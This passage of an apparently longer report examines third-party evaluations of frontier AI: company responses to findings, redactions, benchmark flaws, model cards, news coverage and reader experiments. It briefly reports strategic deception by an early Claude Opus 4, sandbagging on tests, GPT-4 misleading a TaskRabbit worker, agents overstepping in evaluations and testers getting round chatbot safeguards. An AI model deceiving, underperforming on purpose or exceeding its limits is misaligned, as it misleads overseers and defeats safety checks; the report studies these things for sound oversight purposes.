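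Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to a named version of a system and to stated uses, and having evaluators list what they did not examine. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends a separate record of who did the evaluation, what access they had, how they handled conflicts of interest and what others can inspect. Readers could then tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or was unable to look. A single safety score that gave companies credit for openness would obscure this difference, since a company can be very open about a dangerous model.

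An evaluator may find strong evidence that nobody else gets to see, as with METR's heavily redacted study of research at Anthropic. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and that an evaluator with excellent access finds it in 16 of them and raises no false alarms. If every finding is published, 84 models appear clean and 4 of those are flawed, or about 5 percent. If companies remove half of the bad findings, 92 models appear clean and 12 of those are flawed, or about 13 percent. The published reports are much less reliable in the second case, even though the evaluator's work is equally good.

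Some findings should stay secret, such as a working method for getting a model to explain how to make a weapon. But if the company alone decides what to remove, readers can't tell whether it removed a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A government institute with access to the full report could at least tell them whether the redactions changed the report's conclusions.

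## Counts of responses and experiments on readers

A third-party evaluator can publish evidence that a model is dangerous, but usually can't make the company act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searches public records for signs that companies act on such evidence. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

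### Visible responses to outside findings

Casper and colleagues classified 211 of the findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. The last criterion makes it hard for companies to dismiss the findings as irrelevant, but it excludes harms that no framework covers.

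Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers looked for a specific response to each of these in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent.

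A campaigner could write that companies ignored 86 percent of serious findings, and a lobbyist that they ignored only 14 percent of all findings. Both would be using the same 154 cases, but the lobbyist would be dividing by all 1,120 findings, most of which were not adverse. Both would also be wrong to say "ignored". A company that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

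v = a × d

Here v is the share of findings with a visible response, a is the share on which companies acted, and d is the share of those actions that they documented and credited. Casper and colleagues measured v at 14 percent. If companies documented and credited all their actions, they acted on 14 percent of the findings. If they documented and credited half of them, they acted on 28 percent, and if one in five, on 70 percent. The count alone is compatible with any rate of action from 14 to 100 percent.

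Companies probably leave many fixes out of the public record, because evaluators often talk to them privately. METR marks each evaluation it lists in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* as independent or as a partnership with the developer. Five of the six from mid-April 2025 to September 2026 were partnerships, and the other, on DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as informing governments, but the institute also wants enough time to report its results to companies before they release a model. A company that fixes a flaw before release may see no reason to tell the public about it.

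SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to supply a safer version, but the test came too late for Casper and colleagues to include in their count. SecureBio has described the whole episode publicly, but under their rules the new version would count as a response only if OpenAI itself had published the change and credited SecureBio.

A company could also credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, so even a documented response would not show that the evaluator had any influence. Sometimes it isn't clear which finding a fix responds to. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Early versions also complied with dangerous instructions, such as requests for help in planning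 terrorist attacks. Anthropic said it had largely solved the problem of compliance with dangerous instructions by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Someone coding this case would have to decide whether that fix also answers the warning about deception, and on Fortune's account it doesn't.

OpenAI and Casper's team also expect different things from outside testing. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. It also mentions protection against blind spots, but a test that confirms a company's claim doesn't require any change. Casper and colleagues treat evaluation more like an inspection, where any fault found should lead to repairs. A company could consider a year of outside testing successful because most results supported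 its claims, while the evaluators were frustrated that it hadn't responded to the few that didn't.

The true rate of action is therefore almost certainly higher than 14 percent, but outsiders can't tell how much higher. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is little public evidence of companies responding consistently in a way that others can attribute and verify. That is still a serious criticism, because officials and the public have to judge companies on what they can see.

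Governments also did little in public. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), but only one case involved binding action. Few authorities could have taken binding action for most of the period, because California's law took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in the last month of the count. Repeating the count in 2028 would be a much better test of whether officials use evaluation results.

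The case reports in earlier sections describe several companies and evaluators working well together. These cases became known because one side described them, so they may be as unrepresentative as famous quarrels. Casper and colleagues' count suggests that such openness is unusual. They compare AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Requiring companies to reply would also make later counts easier to interpret, because a company that fixed a problem privately could no longer stay silent about it without breaking the rules.

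### Flaws in the tests and gaps in the reports

A company might have good reason to ignore a finding if the test behind it was poor. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and sorted the criticisms into nine groups. These include poor documentation, tests that don't measure what their names suggest, and companies gaming the results. The reviewers work for the Joint Research Centre of the European Commission, which now enforces the AI Act. The Act relies on benchmarks to help identify the riskiest models.

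The reviewers began with one well-known critique from 2021, followed its references and the later papers that cited it, and repeated this for every relevant paper they found. This works well for collecting different kinds of criticism from fields that use different vocabularies. But it can't measure how common the flaws are, because the reviewers kept only papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks. The 110 publications are also not independent evidence, since papers that cite one another may rely on the same few examples. Almost 55 percent of them appeared in 2023 or 2024. Benchmarks may have got worse, but the number of safety benchmarks was also growing very quickly, so critics had more to criticise.

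Two of the problems in the review are relevant to dangerous capabilities. Developers can train a model to underperform on a test (known as sandbagging), and the low score then gives false reassurance. Other research found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company can appear to have made its model safer when it has only made it more capable. This seems to conflict with PropensityBench, which found almost no correlation between ability and safe choices. The results probably differ because the word "safety" covers different things. For instance, a model needs knowledge to avoid false statements, but knowledge may not stop it from choosing a harmful shortcut under pressure.

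*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted what companies disclosed in 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60 percent described uses the model was not meant for. About 20 percent covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings. The paper classifies interpretability as safety-critical information, which is debatable because a developer can test a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities without being able to explain how it works.

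*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched the cards of downloadable models for safety terms. It found terms about information security in the cards of 288 models, and terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. A card could be counted whether it described a detailed test or said that nobody ran one. The paper's more useful result is that popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much developers documented. Widely used models apparently aren't better documented, even though they have more users who might complain about gaps.

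Companies that publish the most are the easiest to audit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covered these reports because they were among the most detailed. Anything they leave out is probably missing from other developers' reports too, but good practice in these three would not be evidence of good practice elsewhere.

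Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score on an Evaluation Card as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only how fully they documented the test. For example, a company could get a perfect score by asking a model ten easy biology questions and reporting every setting, while a company that ran a careful laboratory study but withheld the dangerous details would score lower. The cards also don't assess whether a result is good enough for release, which Reuel and colleagues think depends on the law and the intended use.

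Some organisations do make that kind of judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies and recommends improvements. The institute credits Meta with publishing a safety framework with more detail on how the company identifies risks, but advises Meta and at least one other company to make their thresholds measurable. The European code of practice already requires this of companies that sign it. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades partly reflect its own view of how much caution companies owe the public, though its advice about thresholds may still be right.

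*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by contributors from more than two dozen organisations, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims. It says AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Some contributors work for organisations, such as the certification company UL Solutions, that could gain business from more auditing, but the disclosure counts support their main point.

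### News coverage

Most people learn about evaluations from the news, but there seems to be no quantitative academic study of how the news reports them. Existing studies cover AI risks in general. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined which harms news organisations emphasise in different parts of the world, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage by country and political leaning. Neither measured how often journalists include the conditions attached to a test result.

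There is one small comparison of coverage, from a website run by a machine. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026) compared how 11 news outlets reported on a test of chatbots by the GAO, the congressional auditor that had questioned the Army's Patriot figures in 1992. According to the site, the GAO's report described testers getting round safeguards that had triggered, while the investigator said that the safeguards had failed. The outlets differed over which description to put first. Both descriptions can be true, since a filter may block the first request and let through a reworded one. The disagreement is about what the safeguards were supposed to achieve, as it was with the Patriot and the word "intercepted" in the Gulf War. A person should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

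A larger study could count how often headlines leave out qualifications that appear in the articles. At least three of the four headlines on ChatGPT Agent did this. If this is typical, people who read only headlines will understand the same result differently from people who read whole articles. But four headlines about one product are far too few to establish a pattern, and this account includes them partly because they illustrate the problem.

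### What people understand by "very likely"

Counts of documents and headlines show what people published, but not what readers understood. To measure understanding, researchers need to show the same words to many readers. The largest experiment of this kind used the IPCC's reports. The IPCC defines its probability phrases numerically in a table, so that "unlikely" means a probability below 33 percent and "very likely" means one above 90 percent. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) describes how he and his colleagues tested whether the public reads the phrases this way.

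They obtained almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports, estimated the probability each one conveyed, and gave the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Participants assigned a lower probability to "very likely" than the IPCC did, and a higher probability to "very unlikely".

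The researchers also randomly split the participants into two groups. One saw the sentences as they appear in the reports, together with the table. The other saw the numbers within each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item on the study, 27 percent of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC did, and 40 percent did when given the numbers. Printing the numbers also made people's interpretations more similar across languages.

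The history of climate figures did not show how many readers would look up a precise, easily found definition. In Budescu's experiment, readers had the definitions in front of them, and most still interpreted the phrases differently. Companies therefore have reason to doubt that a definition elsewhere in a long system card will correct the impression left by a short label. Putting the definition in the sentence helps, but even then 60 percent of readers did not interpret the phrases as intended.

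Some of those readers may have understood the phrase and disagreed. According to FERN, one of the researchers said that people let their opinions colour their perceptions. Someone who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent may give a low number for "very likely" because that is what she believes, even when asked what the authors meant. The experiment can't fully separate misunderstanding from disagreement. But the participants had no product to sell, budget to defend or treaty to negotiate, so it does rule out self-interest, which could always explain the differing interpretations in the case reports.

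Budescu also suggested changing the definitions to match how people talk. His team used American participants' everyday understanding of the phrases to choose new ranges, then checked them against the answers from Australia and Britain. About 40 percent of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. The improvement was largest for the two extreme phrases, rising from 16 to 32 percent for "very unlikely" and from 19 to 37 percent for "very likely." A company that uses "High" as a label could similarly ask people what they take it to mean before defining it.

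These results apply only indirectly to dangerous capability evaluations. "Could not rule out" has no official range, so there is no correct reading to compare people's answers with. But the pull towards 50 percent suggests a likely direction of error. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon. If it calls this "very unlikely", readers may well think it means 20 or 30 percent. If it says the model is "very likely" safe, they may think it is only 70 or 80 percent sure. Both wordings would make a small danger seem larger, and the same tendency would make a danger the company believed was large seem smaller.

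Evaluators may object that they have no basis for a number. Budescu acknowledges that many people avoid precise figures because they suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A range answers most of this objection, since a company that writes "between 2 and 30 percent" shows readers both that the danger is uncertain and roughly how likely the company thinks it is, while a company that writes "could not rule out" shows only the uncertainty.

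### Numeracy and unwelcome results

Printing numbers also assumes that people will interpret them fairly. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this with 1,111 American adults. Some saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Got better | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

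Patients did better without the cream, as 84 percent of those who did not use it improved, compared with 75 percent of those who did. The cream can seem to work because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as data on whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer did not always favour the ban.

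People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, they were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. For people who were bad with numbers, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their mathematical skill selectively, checking the figures more carefully when they dislike the obvious answer.

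A later test supported only part of this. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) covered five contentious issues. People were again more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but those with better numerical skills were more accurate whether they liked the answer or not. This evidence is stronger because the sample was more representative and the results don't depend on one issue. Politics probably distorts how people read data, but it now seems doubtful that being good with numbers makes this worse.

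Evaluation results often require the same kind of comparison. The six runs in which Claude entered real systems and the ten in which UK AISI's agents overstepped look similar until readers see the total number of runs in each case. Readers' existing trust or distrust of a company may affect how willing they are to look for those totals. It is unknown whether this happens with AI. The effect could be weaker than it is with guns, because opinions about AI risk may follow party lines less closely.

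### Experiments on AI findings

There seem to be no experiments in which members of the public or officials interpret the result of a real capability test. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 come close. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 to see how their views on the risk changed, and notes how little research of this kind there is. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how different arguments about safety affected their views. Both studies are about arguments, which people may accept or reject without seeing a test score.

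*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects public perceptions of it. Americans recruited online answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Some read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The study had 815 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

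When Hou and colleagues combined the articles about chatbots with those about recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This is some reassurance about verbs such as "tricked" and "lied", which journalists used for GPT-4's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker. The journalists' choice to report that exchange instead of the replication test probably influenced readers more than the verbs did. Hou and colleagues caution that repeated exposure over months could still have an effect. Their participants also read several pages closely, which few people do with the news.

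Of the 815 participants, 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 37 for the change in confidence, so the data are about 37 times as probable if confidence changed than if it didn't. This looks like strong evidence that alarming coverage reduces trust in evaluation.

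The evidence that confidence in testing fell is weaker than it looks, though. Participants answered one set of questions about testing before reading the articles and a different set afterwards, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically, confidence would appear to fall whatever they had read. Hou and colleagues mention the fixed order as a limitation. They could check for this effect by comparing these participants with the other four groups, who answered the same questions, but the reported figure only compares this group's answers before and after reading. The change in views about society is more convincing, because there was only one question about it and the Bayes factor was about 147,000.

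If the drop in confidence is real, companies that publish alarming results to show how carefully they test might lead readers to take the danger seriously but conclude that testing doesn't work. But the articles were about risk in general, and a report that describes both a danger and a successful fix could have a different effect.

The way people receive information can matter too. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) gave half of 140 participants an interactive guide to the uses and risks of facial recognition, and the other half a simpler presentation. Among the guide's users, 53 percent thought it gave a comprehensive view of risks, benefits and ways to reduce harm, compared with 32 percent of the other group. With 70 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 5 to 37 percentage points. The question also measured only whether people thought they had a balanced picture, which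 a misleading guide could make them think too.

Another experiment suggests that evaluators, who often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, may misread it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people each answered 50 questions about which parts of such a text had influenced the model's later steps. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and the best participant scored 48 percent. Expertise and extra time made no real difference. This supports Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to stop relying on what its models had written about the hacking incidents and to test the models with altered evidence instead. The finding matters less when UK AISI staff read transcripts to find cheating, because they can see what the model did even if they are wrong about why.

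It would not be difficult to test directly how people read evaluation results. Researchers could show one group OpenAI's statement that it was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and show another group the same statement plus the sentence about the lack of definitive evidence. Both groups would then estimate the chance that the model could really help a novice. If estimates typically vary by about 25 points around the average, and the extra sentence lowers the average by 10 points, about 100 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each participant, 200 people would cost $3,300. Officials would be harder to recruit but worth including, since they may have to decide what a company does next.
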